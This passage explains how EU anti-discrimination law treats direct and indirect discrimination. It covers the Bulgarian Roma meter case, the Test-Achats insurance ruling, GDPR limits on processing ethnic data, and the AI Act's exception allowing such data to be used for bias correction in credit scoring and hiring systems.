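European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans both in employment, education, health care and services such as loans. A neutral practice counts as indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Countries may also take measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, which leaves more room for race-specific help than US constitutional law does.

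A neutral practice can count as direct discrimination if ethnicity is the reason for it. In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had installed meters at normal height in most places but six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not see them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also complain.

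The Court of Justice reached a result similar to Manhart's on accurate generalisations. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same but let countries permit differences based on reliable actuarial data. In Test-Achats (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer association, the Court struck down this exception with effect from December 2012. It reasoned more narrowly than the US Supreme Court, finding that an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment of the sexes. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had gone further, arguing that insurers used sex as a convenient substitute for facts about how people live.

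The ruling did not require equal average prices. In guidelines on applying it, the European Commission said that car insurers could still charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men drive more of them. Insurers may use a factor that correlates with sex if it also predicts risk in its own right. This is similar to the US Federal Reserve's view of proxies.

EU law differs most from US law in how it treats data on race. The General Data Protection Regulation classes racial or ethnic origin as a special category of data, which organisations may not process unless a specific exception applies. A European lender may therefore be unable to check whether its true positive rates differ between ethnic groups.

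The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and hiring tools, process sensitive data such as race where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

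In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would extend this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The amendments would also replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states kept the wider scope but restored "strictly necessary". They also agreed to postpone the main duties for systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

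These terms suit an audit, or a method like Yang and Dobbie's that uses race only in training, but not separate cut-offs, which require a lender to know every new applicant's race for as long as it uses the rule. Permission to process the data also does not make a decision based on race lawful, because the Racial Equality Directive still applies to whatever the lender does with the corrected model.
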